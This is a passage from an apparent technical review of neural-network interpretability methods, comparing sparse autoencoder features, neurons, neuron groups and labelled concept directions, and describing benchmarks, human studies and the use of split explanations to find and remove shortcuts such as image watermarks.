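The main argument for SAE features is that many neurons are polysemantic. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fereidouni and colleagues in which SAE features were more specific to one meaning than individual neurons were. A circuit of 200 SAE features could therefore be easier to understand than an equally faithful circuit of 200 neurons.

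The main argument for neurons is that they are the model's own units. Using them introduces no reconstruction error and requires no extra training. They are also available at every stage of the model's training, whereas an SAE may need retraining as the model changes.

SAE features can also divide a concept in misleading ways. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one feature with several narrower ones. A "day of the week" feature, for example, might become seven features, one for each day, and its relevance would then be spread over seven components only because someone chose a larger SAE.

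Feature absorption is worse for attribution. Suppose a layer represents "US state" by $(1, 0)$ and "Texas" by $(0, 1)$, and the word "Texas" activates both at strength 1. An SAE's sparsity penalty favours rebuilding $(1, 1)$ with a single diagonal feature. With a context vector of $(2, 1)$, the separate directions would have relevances of 2 and 1. The merged feature, which a researcher would probably name "Texas", has a relevance of 3, so the explanation gives "US state" no credit even though it had the larger relevance.

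Adding more features doesn't always help isolate a concept. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and ask when a group of SAE features can pick out exactly that set. In an SAE that uses ReLU, each feature activates on one side of a flat boundary. For example, if three dogs are at positions 1, 2 and 3 on a line and only those at 1 and 3 are terriers, any group of features that activates on both terriers also activates on the dog between them, however many features it contains. The problem is therefore most likely with nested concepts, where a narrow concept has to be separated from the rest of a broad one.

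*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also lists dead features and duplicates among the known failures of SAEs.

### When the concept is already known

If SAE features were the model's real concepts, they should be good at detecting concepts. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this with activations from Gemma-2-9B on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They built the SAE classifiers by fitting a logistic regression to the features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used the model's activations directly.

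They then considered a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE classifiers to the options changed the choice on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average improvement when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong, and they often did worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because it responded to the English phrase rather than the idea.

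SAE classifiers won less often against stronger baselines. When they used only the last token, they beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when they could use every token, but fell to 8.7% once Kantamneni and colleagues gave the baselines a good way to use every token too. SAEs helped the researchers notice that a well-known grammar dataset contained many wrong labels, though ordinary logistic regression could also find these.

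In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both concept detection and steering, which means changing activations so that the model writes about a concept. They used 500 concepts at each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, taken from descriptions of the SAEs' own features. For each concept, the supervised methods got 144 examples, half of which contained it. Another language model rated the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The steering score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings.

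| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE feature chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Much of the SAEs' problem with detection came from bad descriptions, since choosing the feature with labelled examples raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering. The linear classifier was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, so the direction that best detects a concept may not be the one that adds it, as with stripes and brightness.

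Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench was unfair to SAEs. They matched the features of Gemma 2's SAEs to tags that users had given to Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. SAEs then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but still trailed prompting. This shows that some SAE features steer well. However, the method first discarded features that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches, so a user may not find a feature for the concept they want.

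Labels therefore seem better for a concept that someone can already name and give examples of. But none of these tests measures how well a method divides a logit, and a labelled direction can't reveal a reason that nobody thought to label.

### Groups of neurons

A third option is to look for neurons that tend to be active together. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied semi-non-negative matrix factorisation to MLP activations. With one row of $A$ per token, the method finds

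$$A \approx ZV, \qquad Z \ge 0$$

Unlike ordinary NMF, this method allows negative entries in the directions $V$, because a language model's MLP activations are often negative. It sets all but the largest few entries of each direction to zero, so each direction corresponds to a small group of neurons. Multiplying a group's direction by the down-projection gives what the group adds to the residual stream.

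Shafran and colleagues amplified each of 100 groups per layer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B while the model continued the phrase "I think that". The groups steered the text better than SAE features at every layer tested, and often matched or beat a difference of averages learned from labelled sentences. They detected concepts about as well as publicly available SAEs.

The groups also show how a model can build a specific concept from a general one. In GPT-2, the groups for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying Thursday's own neurons raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and "Wednesday" by 0.6, and lowered those of the other five days. A core neuron is therefore part of seven narrow concepts and one broad one, which an explanation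 with one component per neuron can't represent.

Shafran and colleagues used fewer than 500 groups per layer, while a typical SAE has thousands of features. The factorisation also leaves a reconstruction error, whereas splitting by single neurons is exact.

### How much the explanation changes

A circuit that works on average may not describe what happens on each input. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that example's circuit. The task's circuit consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits. They defined reuse as the share of each example's circuit that belonged to the task's circuit.

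Specificity was measured by setting a circuit's activations to zero. The specificity gap is how much more a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is zeroed than when another task's circuit is. The first figure in each cell below comes from a method based on Integrated Gradients and the second from RelP.

| Units | Median reuse | Specificity gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLP blocks | 88.6%, 78.4% | 0.7, 5.4 |
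| MLP neurons | 3.9%, 4.5% | 29.4, 26.8 |

Large units recur across examples, but mostly because every task requires them. Few neurons recur, but those that do are much more specific to their task. SAE features in Gemma-2-2B were reused only slightly more than neurons and were about as specific, so they didn't solve the problem of finding units that are both widely reused and task-specific.

The low reuse is compatible with the 200-neuron result. Arora and colleagues averaged scores over sentences built from the same template, while Li and Subramani used more varied tasks and much larger circuits. Even 1% of the neurons in their models is more than 2,000, and many of the lower-ranked ones may contribute little. Someone who wants to explain a particular answer should still score the neurons on that answer rather than rely on a circuit for the task.

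The attribution method also affects which neurons end up in the circuit. For the same task, Integrated Gradients and RelP produced neuron circuits with an overlap of only 0.16, where 1 means the circuits are identical and 0 means they share no neurons.

SAE features have another source of instability. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) studied TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ features with the highest positive scores and set the rest to zero. An attribution graph uses gradients to predict how changing one feature will affect the features in the next layer, but this assumes that the same features stay active.

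Suppose $k$ is 2 and three features have scores of 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.2, the second feature drops out and falls to 0, and the third takes its place, rising from 0 to 2.9. The graph instead predicts that the second feature falls only from 3 to 2.8.

In five public pairs of SAEs for small Pythia language models, removing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74–89% of cases. Features that became active or inactive accounted for most of the total change. Li corrected the graph by predicting the new scores and then choosing the top $k$ again. In one pair, this cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change.

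The correction made it worse at predicting the model's output on subject-verb agreement. When a feature enters or leaves, the SAE's reconstruction jumps more than the model's activations do. Much of the change in the graph therefore comes from the SAE's selection rule, not from the model. In a pair of SAEs that used ReLU instead of a top-$k$ rule, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. MLP neurons have no such cut-off, so explanations that use them avoid this problem.

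## Testing and comparing the three approaches

Even random directions produce components that add up to the prediction, so conservation doesn't show that a split is good. The components should also affect the model's output, differ from one another, and give people information they can use. Concept deletion and the circuit tests for language models check the effect on the output by changing activations inside the network. Patch-flipping changes the image instead, so it also checks whether the heatmaps highlight the right places.

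### From one heatmap to several

With one heatmap, patch-flipping removes the most relevant patches first and measures the area under the class-score curve, where lower is better:

$$\text{AUPC} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau=1}^{T} w(\tau)\,\frac{f(x^{(\tau-1)}) + f(x^{(\tau)})}{2}\right]$$

Here $x^{(\tau)}$ is the image after $\tau$ steps, $w(\tau)$ is the share of patches removed at step $\tau$, and the average runs over test images. Chormai and colleagues print a minus sign instead of the plus, which looks like a misprint because the result would not be an area. They also set negative class scores to zero, so only evidence for the class counts.

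An image of 224 × 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 × 16. The test removes one patch in the first step, four in the second, nine in the third and so on, and fills each gap using the surrounding pixels. Without the filling, the score might fall just because the image has holes in it. A variant starts from an empty image and adds patches, but then the filling step would have to generate most of the photograph.

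To test several components together, Chormai and colleagues rank the image patches by relevance separately for each component. At each step, they remove the top patches from every ranking. If two rankings share a top patch, they can remove it only once, so when components overlap, each step removes less of the image and the score is worse.

Take an image with four patches that contribute 4, 3, 2 and 1 to a class score of 10, and suppose that removing a patch removes exactly its contribution. Each of two components selects one patch per step. If component 1 is $(4, 0, 2, 0)$ and component 2 is $(0, 3, 0, 1)$, the first step removes the patches worth 4 and 3, and the score falls from 10 to 3. The next step removes the other two, and the score is 0. With four equally weighted steps, the area is

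$$\tfrac14\left(\tfrac{10+3}{2} + \tfrac{3+0}{2} + 0 + 0\right) = 2$$

If both components are $(2, 1.5, 1, 0.5)$ instead, they always select the same patch. The score then falls to 6, 3, 1 and then 0, and the area is 3.75, the same as for the ordinary heatmap.

The table also gives the separability and peakness of these splits. Both measures depend only on the heatmaps, and higher values are better. The table includes a third split, in which the components partly cancel.

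| Split | Component 1 | Component 2 | Patch-flipping area | Separability | Peakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different places | 4, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 3, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 4 | 7 |
| Same places | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 | 3.75 | 0 | 4 |
| Different places, with cancellation | 9, −5, 2, 0 | −5, 8, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 14 | 17 |

Cancellation more than triples the separability, although it only makes the explanation harder to read. Patch-flipping isn't affected, because the order of the patches stays the same.

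Patch-flipping has a different weakness because it can treat nearly identical components as perfectly separate. Suppose two patches each contribute 6.1, and the components are $(3.1, 3.0)$ and $(3.0, 3.1)$. The top-ranked patch differs between the components, so the test removes both patches at once, as it would for perfectly separate components, even though their separability is only $6.2 - 6.1 = 0.1$. It therefore makes sense to report both kinds of measure, although neither can detect a good split of concepts that share the same pixels, such as colour and shape.

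### The 2022 benchmark

Chormai and colleagues used parallel patch-flipping to compare DRSA with components from neurons and from labelled concepts. Every method had four components, and lower scores are better. They first posted the results in 2022, so the benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It doesn't include CRAFT, FACE, DUNE or any sparse autoencoders.

| Source of the components | VGG16, LRP | VGG16, Shapley | NFNet-F0, LRP | ResNet18, LRP |
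|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heatmap, no split | 5.97 | 5.54 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random subspaces | 4.07 | 2.96 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Network Dissection | 3.36 | 3.30 | – | – |
| IBD | – | – | – | 2.57 |
| DRSA without the context vector | 3.20 | 2.76 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 2.52 | 1.96 | 2.16 |
| Largest error bar | ±0.20 | ±0.25 | ±0.08 | ±0.40 |

DRSA had the best score in every column, though it tied for first on NFNet-F0. But no column contains both Network Dissection and IBD, so the benchmark can't rank neurons against labelled directions. The ResNet18 column also covers a different task, with seven scene classes from the Places365 dataset instead of the 50 ImageNet classes used in the other columns.

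The row for random subspaces is the most informative. On VGG16 with LRP, they reduced the score from 5.97 to 4.07 without finding any concepts. Much of this improvement probably comes from the procedure itself, which removes 14 patches in the first three steps with one ranking but 56 with four rankings that don't overlap. A method therefore has to beat the random subspaces, not just the ordinary heatmap, to show that it has found concepts.

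Network Dissection passed this test with LRP but not with Shapley values, where random subspaces scored 2.96 and Network Dissection scored 3.30. The same happened on a second version of VGG16, where the Shapley scores were 2.78 and 3.03. These scores come from only ten images per class, which is too few to conclude that named neurons are worse than random directions, but the scores give no sign that named neurons are better.

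The set-up also put Network Dissection at a disadvantage. Chormai and colleagues dropped its usual cut-off and named every channel after its best match, even if the match was poor. At layer Conv4_3 this produced 114 concepts, of which only 51 would have passed the cut-off. They ranked the concepts for each image by relevance per channel. With 512 channels in the layer, the 114 concepts average about 4.5 channels each, so four concepts would cover about 18 channels, whereas DRSA's four components use all 512.

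DRSA also has the advantage of fitting its subspaces to the class being explained, using 500 training images. This is legitimate because the test images are new, but Network Dissection uses the same named channels for every class. IBD is in between, since it selects concepts for each class from a fixed dictionary. DRSA's objective also rewards components that are each highly relevant on a few patches. Such components tend to be in different places, which the test also rewards. Neither the objective nor the test rewards components for having names, although names are the main reason to use labelled concepts.

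The gap between DRSA and IBD on ResNet18 is 0.41, about the same as the largest error bar in that column. Both methods were tested on the same seven classes, so comparing them class by class could be more conclusive than comparing error bars. But seven classes are too few to settle whether searching without labels is better than using them.

The benchmark also gives mixed evidence on the context vector. Including it improved the score on VGG16 from 3.20 to 2.81, but on NFNet-F0 DRSA scored 1.96 with or without it. The context vector did raise separability on NFNet-F0 from 1.13 to 1.94, and peakness from 0.022 to 0.034. Cancellation could produce this pattern, because it makes the heatmaps more extreme without changing the order of the patches. Or the components may really have been more distinct in ways that patch-flipping missed.

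### A test with known sounds

With photographs, nobody knows in advance what the right components are. Harck (2024) avoided this problem by building a dataset from artificial sounds in *Disentangled Explanations for Neural Network Predictions on Audio Data*, a master's thesis supervised by two of DRSA's authors. The dataset has two classes with 2,000 one-second recordings each. Every recording combines up to four sounds specific to its class with five random sounds and some noise. The sounds specific to the first class are a pulsing bass, a rising tone, a wavering tone and a high-pitched buzz.

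The classifier was a small convolutional network that received each recording as a spectrogram, an image that shows how strong each frequency is at each moment. It classified 99.9% of the recordings correctly. Harck then ran DRSA on the network's third convolutional layer, with four subspaces to match the four sounds.

For the first class, three subspaces matched the bass, the rising tone and the wavering tone. The remaining subspace seemed to respond to combinations of these three. The buzz had no component of its own and apparently shared one with the bass. Harck checked the matches by eye and by ear, using each heatmap to filter the recording so that the component could be heard. A companion page, *Explanations on Synthetic Data*, has these recordings alongside the originals. Filtering with the ordinary heatmap produced something like the original with the noise removed, which was little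 help in identifying the sounds the network used.

DRSA found three of the four sounds, but missing the buzz may not be a failure of the method. The buzz received the least relevance in the ordinary heatmaps and resembled the random sounds, so the network may have relied on it very little. The dataset shows which sounds were present but not which ones the network used. Deleting the buzz from the recordings and measuring the change in the class score would help distinguish a failure of DRSA from a correct description of the network.

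DRSA could have produced the successful matches just by dividing the spectrogram into frequency bands, because the sounds occupy different ranges, with the bass at 100–150 Hz and the wavering tone at 800–1,000 Hz. A harder test would use two sounds in the same band that differ only in rhythm.

Harck investigated this concern with the second network, which sorted three-second clips of real music into ten genres with 82.5% accuracy. Some of its components were easy to recognise. For hip-hop, one contained vocals and another drums, although two others both highlighted the kick drum. Components for low-frequency sounds appeared in every genre, as expected if DRSA were only splitting the clips by pitch.

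To check whether the subspaces were only frequency bands, Harck split each genre's explanations ten times, once with the subspaces learned for each of the ten genres. Every genre got its best patch-flipping score from its own subspaces. If the subspaces were only frequency bands, those for jazz should have worked about as well on hip-hop as hip-hop's own, so this is good evidence that the components are more than frequency bands. The result also shows that a method does better on this test when it is fitted to the class, which makes DRSA's lead over Network Dissection in the 2022 benchmark less impressive.

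Rock was a partial exception. No set of subspaces improved much on the ordinary heatmap, and the blues subspaces did almost as well as rock's own. Harck connects this to known labelling errors in the dataset, where some "rock" clips are really blues or country.

The music experiment also showed the weakness of parallel patch-flipping. At the fourth convolutional layer, DRSA scored 0.537, DRSA without the context vector 0.540, and random subspaces 0.561, with error bars of up to 0.066. The ordinary heatmap scored 0.975. Random subspaces achieved nearly all of DRSA's improvement over the ordinary heatmap, even though their heatmaps were clearly less distinct than DRSA's on the artificial sounds. Harck suggests that random components may differ only in fine detail, as $(3.1, 3.0)$ and $(3.0, 3.1)$ do, and that this is enough for each to select a different patch.

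How removed patches are filled also matters for audio. Harck found that filling a patch from its surroundings created misleading patterns in spectrograms, so the music test replaced removed patches with zeros. The network was trained on spectrograms with randomly blanked regions, so blank patches were less likely to distort its output. Scores from this test are therefore hard to compare with scores from tests on photographs.

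### Newer comparisons

Kůr and colleagues describe all three approaches in a common notation. They define a concept as a function that gives each input a value from 0 to 1, and add a detector that estimates this value from the network's activations. The detector reads one activation in the neuron approach, while in the labelled approach it is a classifier trained on examples. Methods without labels learn a set of detectors together with a decoder, which turns the concept values back into activations.

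Their reconstruction guarantees need the decoder, so they don't apply to a labelled detector such as TCAV's on its own. Their experiments also compared only label-free methods. But the framework suggests a fairer comparison than patch-flipping. One could give each approach the same number of concepts and compare their completeness errors, which don't penalise concepts for sharing pixels. Random directions can also be complete, so a test on people would still be necessary.

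Other recent benchmarks compare two approaches at a time. AxBench tested labelled directions against SAE features in language models, and the DUNE experiments tested divided neurons against SAEs, mostly in image networks. Their models, tasks and scores differ too much to combine the results into a single ranking.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) raises a more basic problem with how researchers test unit names. Most human studies measure only recall or something close to it. Participants typically see the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the proposed name fits them. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs and the proposed name is "animal". The name fits every image, so it gets a perfect score, although most animals don't activate the neuron. A better test would also include other animals and check whether the neuron responds to them. Network Dissection's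 human ratings have this weakness because the raters saw only the 15 regions that activated each channel most.

The same study criticises TCAV for not evaluating at all whether its concept directions are good. That seems slightly harsh, because the original TCAV experiments included sorting images by how well they matched a direction and inspecting the results. Still, inspecting a few sorted images is a much weaker test than a score on new examples.

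### Whether the components help people

In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat and colleagues tested CRP on people without special expertise. They trained two image classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the image. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and had to decide whether the border had influenced the prediction. Some explanations were ordinary heatmaps from LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP (which estimates Shapley values) or Grad-CAM (which makes coarse heatmaps from a late layer). The CRP explanations combined heatmaps for individual channels with example images chosen by relevance.

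With CRP, participants recognised the border's influence 89.1% of the time and correctly ruled it out 72.6% of the time. Grad-CAM was next best, at 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated Gradients was close to guessing, at 53.7% and 49.7%. If the reported margins are standard errors, participants gave about 170 answers per method for each classifier, and CRP's lead over every other method was statistically significant.

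Participants who saw Integrated Gradients did worst but were the most confident, at about 77%. Those who saw CRP were about 76% confident but gave their explanations the lowest clarity ratings. Confidence and perceived clarity are therefore poor substitutes for measuring what people can do with an explanation.

Participants in the CRP study already knew which flaw to look for, which is easier than finding an unknown one. They received both the separate heatmaps and the example images, so the study can't show how much the split itself contributed. Even with CRP, participants wrongly said the model was using the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it wasn't.

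Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT with a more general task. Participants studied images along with the model's predictions and an explanation of each prediction. They then guessed the model's predictions for new images. The utility score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations. A score above 1 means the explanations helped.

The test has three scenarios: telling huskies from wolves with a biased model, classifying leaves that are difficult for non-experts, and understanding a model's mistakes on kit foxes and red foxes. All three come from a 2021 benchmark that Colin, Fel and colleagues built with 1,150 online participants. That count is for the benchmark, not the CRAFT experiment.

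| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE (clustered image segments) | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Gradient heatmap | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |

With the huskies and wolves, participants who saw CRAFT's explanations predicted the model's answer 94% of the time on average, compared with 62% for those who saw no explanations. With leaves, CRAFT was only slightly better than a simple gradient heatmap. With foxes, no method helped, and participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were right only 52% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw none. ACE, the clustering method that Ghorbani and colleagues introduced in 2019, did even worse on the foxes, so presenting an explanation as concepts does not guarantee that people will understand the model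 better.

The version without heatmaps is a useful control because it shows participants the concepts but not where they occur in each image. Adding the heatmaps raised utility from 1.38 to 1.53 for the huskies and wolves, but had little effect in the other scenarios.

In a separate experiment, Fel and colleagues tested whether CRAFT's concepts are coherent. They asked 36 machine learning experts and 37 non-experts to find the odd one out in sets of five image crops, four from one concept and one from another concept of the same class. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The experts succeeded 70% of the time and the non-experts 61%. For the narrower sub-concepts that CRAFT extracts from an earlier layer, the rates were 75% and 67%, though the improvement was statistically significant only for the non-experts.

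The participants also saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better. About three quarters of the answers favoured the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a crop usually resembles a small group of similar images more than the larger group that contains them.

More recent studies use similar tasks. In *VisionLogic* (2025), participants learn from images, explanations and predictions, then predict the model's output from the images alone. The whole task takes about five to seven minutes, which may be enough to notice one obvious rule but is short for learning how a model combines several concepts.

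*ConEx* (2026) describes a study of whether 58 people understand the concepts themselves. Participants see an image with one concept highlighted and choose the matching concept from five candidates of the same class. They also say which candidates they recognise and describe each of those in one or two words. A program then compares the descriptions, which should be similar when different people describe the same concept and different when they describe different concepts. Two components that participants call "fur" and "hair", for example, may be duplicates even when their heatmaps don't overlap, and separability can't detect such duplicates. But someone could recognise and name every component and still be unable to predict the model's answer, so a study like this can't replace the prediction tests.

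## Using components to find and remove a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data but has nothing to do with the task. Relying on one is called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the example of a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from markers that differed between hospitals. Test accuracy often doesn't reveal this problem, because the test images usually contain the same shortcut as the training images. A split explanation could reveal the shortcut if it gets its own component.

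### Finding a watermark without labels

VGG16 has a known shortcut for the ImageNet class "carton". Many of the training photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters near the centre, and the presence of these characters raises the network's score for the class. Chormai and colleagues used DRSA, their search for highly relevant subspaces, to split layer Conv4_3 into four components. In heatmaps for a few training images, the fourth component clearly highlighted the watermark when it was easy to see.

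To measure how well this component detected the watermark, they labelled 100 other carton images by hand, 42 of which had the watermark. They ranked the images by the component's positive relevance and got an AUROC of 0.909. For comparison, they used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which clusters whole heatmaps to find groups of images that the network classifies for similar reasons. With four clusters, the most useful cluster had an AUROC of 0.842.

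The gap is suggestive but not conclusive, because each AUROC is based on 100 images and has a standard error of about 0.03 to 0.04. Chormai and colleagues also replaced SpRAy's usual clustering algorithm with a simpler one. They expect DRSA to have a larger advantage when a shortcut appears in different places, which is plausible because the whole heatmaps would then look less alike. They knew about the watermark before they started, so the study shows that DRSA can isolate a shortcut but gives weaker evidence about whether a user would notice an unfamiliar one.

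### Subtracting the watermark's relevance

Once a user has identified the component, the simplest correction is to subtract its relevance $R_k$ from the class score. This worked imperfectly because the watermark component also contained other contributions, especially negative ones. Subtracting a negative contribution would raise the carton score. Chormai and colleagues therefore subtracted only the relevance above the component's average for carton training images:

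$$f_{\text{refined}}(x) = f(x) - \max\left(0,\; R_k(x) - \mathbb{E}[R_k]\right)$$

Suppose an image has a carton score of 12, the watermark component contributes 5, and its average contribution is 3. The corrected score is $12 - (5 - 3) = 10$. If the component contributes 1 instead, the score stays at 12. The correction leaves the network's weights unchanged, but it needs a backward pass to calculate $R_k$ for each image.

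To test the correction, they made a five-way classification task from "carton" and the four classes that VGG16 most often confused with it: crate, envelope, packet and safe. They pasted a half-transparent watermark onto 25% of the non-carton images, and accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. The correction recovered 3.6 percentage points. Subtracting any of the other three components helped less, which is good evidence that the improvement came from subtracting the watermark component rather than from lowering the carton score in general. The correction left accuracy on clean images about the same.

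Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) recovered 4.8 points by retraining the network's last layer on a training set in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. Chormai and colleagues created this set by pasting watermarks onto non-carton training images, and DFR worked better the more images they watermarked.

DFR therefore had the advantage of training on the same kind of altered images used in the test. DRSA didn't need any altered images, which matters when a shortcut is harder to add to a photograph than a watermark is. But someone who can easily make such images would probably do better to retrain the last layer.

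### Tracing a watermark to individual channels

With CRP, which sends relevance through one channel at a time, the search can start from a suspicious part of a single heatmap. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph that VGG16 classified as a safe. The ordinary heatmap highlighted a band across the middle, where there was a watermark. They added up each channel's relevance inside this band and looked at example images for the channels with the highest totals.

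The images that activated these channels most strongly showed white strokes but no watermarks. Images chosen by relevance showed white strokes in written characters, which made the shortcut much easier to recognise.

Achtibat and colleagues then switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another by setting their activations to zero. The network became less confident in "safe", but the watermark wasn't decisive, so the network must also have used other evidence. For a photograph of a man standing in water, which the network classified as "swimming trunks", the most relevant channels responded to skin, hair and water. By contrast, switching off the channels for bare skin quickly reduced the network's confidence.

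They also searched in the opposite direction, from a channel to the classes that use it. Channel 361, one of the watermark channels, was highly relevant for "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Images in all five classes had similar watermarks, some hard to see. The search began with one photograph of a safe and uncovered a problem in at least six classes. DRSA's carton components couldn't have shown this because they were specific to one class.

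In a network trained to classify skin lesions, Achtibat and colleagues also found a channel that responded to colourful band-aids. To test its effect, they copied the activations from the band-aid region of one image into those of 160 images without band-aids. On average, this raised the score for a benign mole more than the score for any other class. Replacing band-aid activations with those of plain skin had the opposite effect. This shortcut is dangerous because a band-aid next to a melanoma could make the network more likely to classify the melanoma as harmless.

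Switching off one unit can fail to reveal a shortcut that is spread over several units. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested eight SAE features in an aircraft classifier. Suppressing one feature across the whole image lowered the correct class's logit by only 0.098 on average, but blurring the regions that the features identified had a much larger effect. A small change after removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept.

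### Auditing named concepts with ICON

When the possible shortcuts are known, an auditor can label them and test whether the model uses them. The usual test is a linear probe, a classifier like the ones that produce concept activation vectors. But when concepts occur together in the data, a probe may detect a concept that the network does not use.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, address this by analysing all the labelled concepts together. ICON stands for "independent canonical concepts". Put the activations of the audit images in a matrix $H$, with one row per image, and their concept labels in a matrix $C$. The outcome that the model predicts, such as melanoma, is also a column of $C$. After standardising every column, the method has four steps:

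1. Find weight vectors $u$ and $v$ of length one that maximise $\mathrm{Cov}(Hu, Cv)$. This gives each image an activation score, $Hu$, and a concept score, $Cv$, that vary together as much as possible.
2. Remove what these scores explain from $H$ and $C$, and repeat. Scores from different rounds are orthogonal, so they don't count the same variation twice.
3. In each round, rank the concepts by the size of their weights in $v$. Add them in that order to a regression that predicts the activation score, and credit each concept only with the extra variance it explains.
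4. Convert these amounts into shares of the layer's total variance and add them up over the rounds. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

Suppose sex explains 30% of the variance of an activation score by itself, income explains 12% by itself, and the two together explain 31%. If sex has the larger weight, ICON credits it with 30% and income with the remaining 1%. In the opposite order, income would get 12% and sex 19%. The data can't determine which concept should get the shared part, so ICON's rule is a convention, chosen to avoid false alarms about concepts that are merely correlated with the real shortcut.

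The shares always add up to 100%, but they divide the variation between images, not the score of a single image. For example, ICON could show that a model relies heavily on sex, but not how much sex contributed to one patient's result.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a set of simulated images for which they could calculate each concept's true importance. They measured error on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last hidden layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 compared with 0.15.

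They then inserted the outline of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma training images from ISIC 2019, a public dataset of skin lesion images. As this percentage rose, the lens's share of the output variance that ICON could explain rose from about 0% to 43%. For a network trained without the lens, the lens's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers, even when the lens and melanoma were strongly correlated in the audit images. With the linear probe, the lens's share for this network was up to 12%.

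The test of rising reliance was fairly favourable to ICON, because the lens and melanoma had a correlation of only 0.30 in the audit images. If a shortcut almost always accompanies the outcome, ICON may attribute their shared variance to the outcome and underestimate the shortcut. This is less likely if the two often occur separately in the audit images.

The third test used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One network distinguished binge drinkers from people who never binge drink with 60.0% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. In ICON's analysis, sex explained more of the output than any other concept, and drinking status explained almost nothing further. Rane and colleagues then retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, and accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop strongly supports the conclusion that sex was the main shortcut,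 though the remaining 3.3 points above chance could reflect a weak real signal or another shortcut.

The other network estimated people's age from their scans, with an average error of 2.89 years. ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to actual age, and Rane and colleagues found no substantial shortcut among the 30 concepts they supplied. The linear probe ranked employment status highest after age, but a statistical test that controlled for age and the other tested concepts found no significant link between employment and the network's output. The test did find small links for three concepts, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

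About 22% of the output's variance remained unexplained. Some of this is expected, because age can't fully explain the estimates of a network that makes errors. The unexplained share could also include a shortcut that nobody had listed, and ICON can't tell such a shortcut apart from the network's errors.

### What each approach needs and could miss

| Approach | What the user needs in advance | What it could miss |
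|---|---|---|
| DRSA | Images of one class and a number of components | A shortcut that shares a component with other evidence, or that nobody recognises |
| CRP | A suspicious prediction or image region | A shortcut spread over many channels, or absent from the images examined |
| ICON | A list of possible shortcuts and labelled images | A shortcut missing from the list, or one that the network encodes nonlinearly |

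ICON needs few labels if the list of concepts is short. In the simulations, its accuracy levelled off at about 250 images. DRSA needs no labels, but it searches only for evidence in favour of a class, so it would be more likely to find the band-aid shortcut in benign moles than in melanomas.

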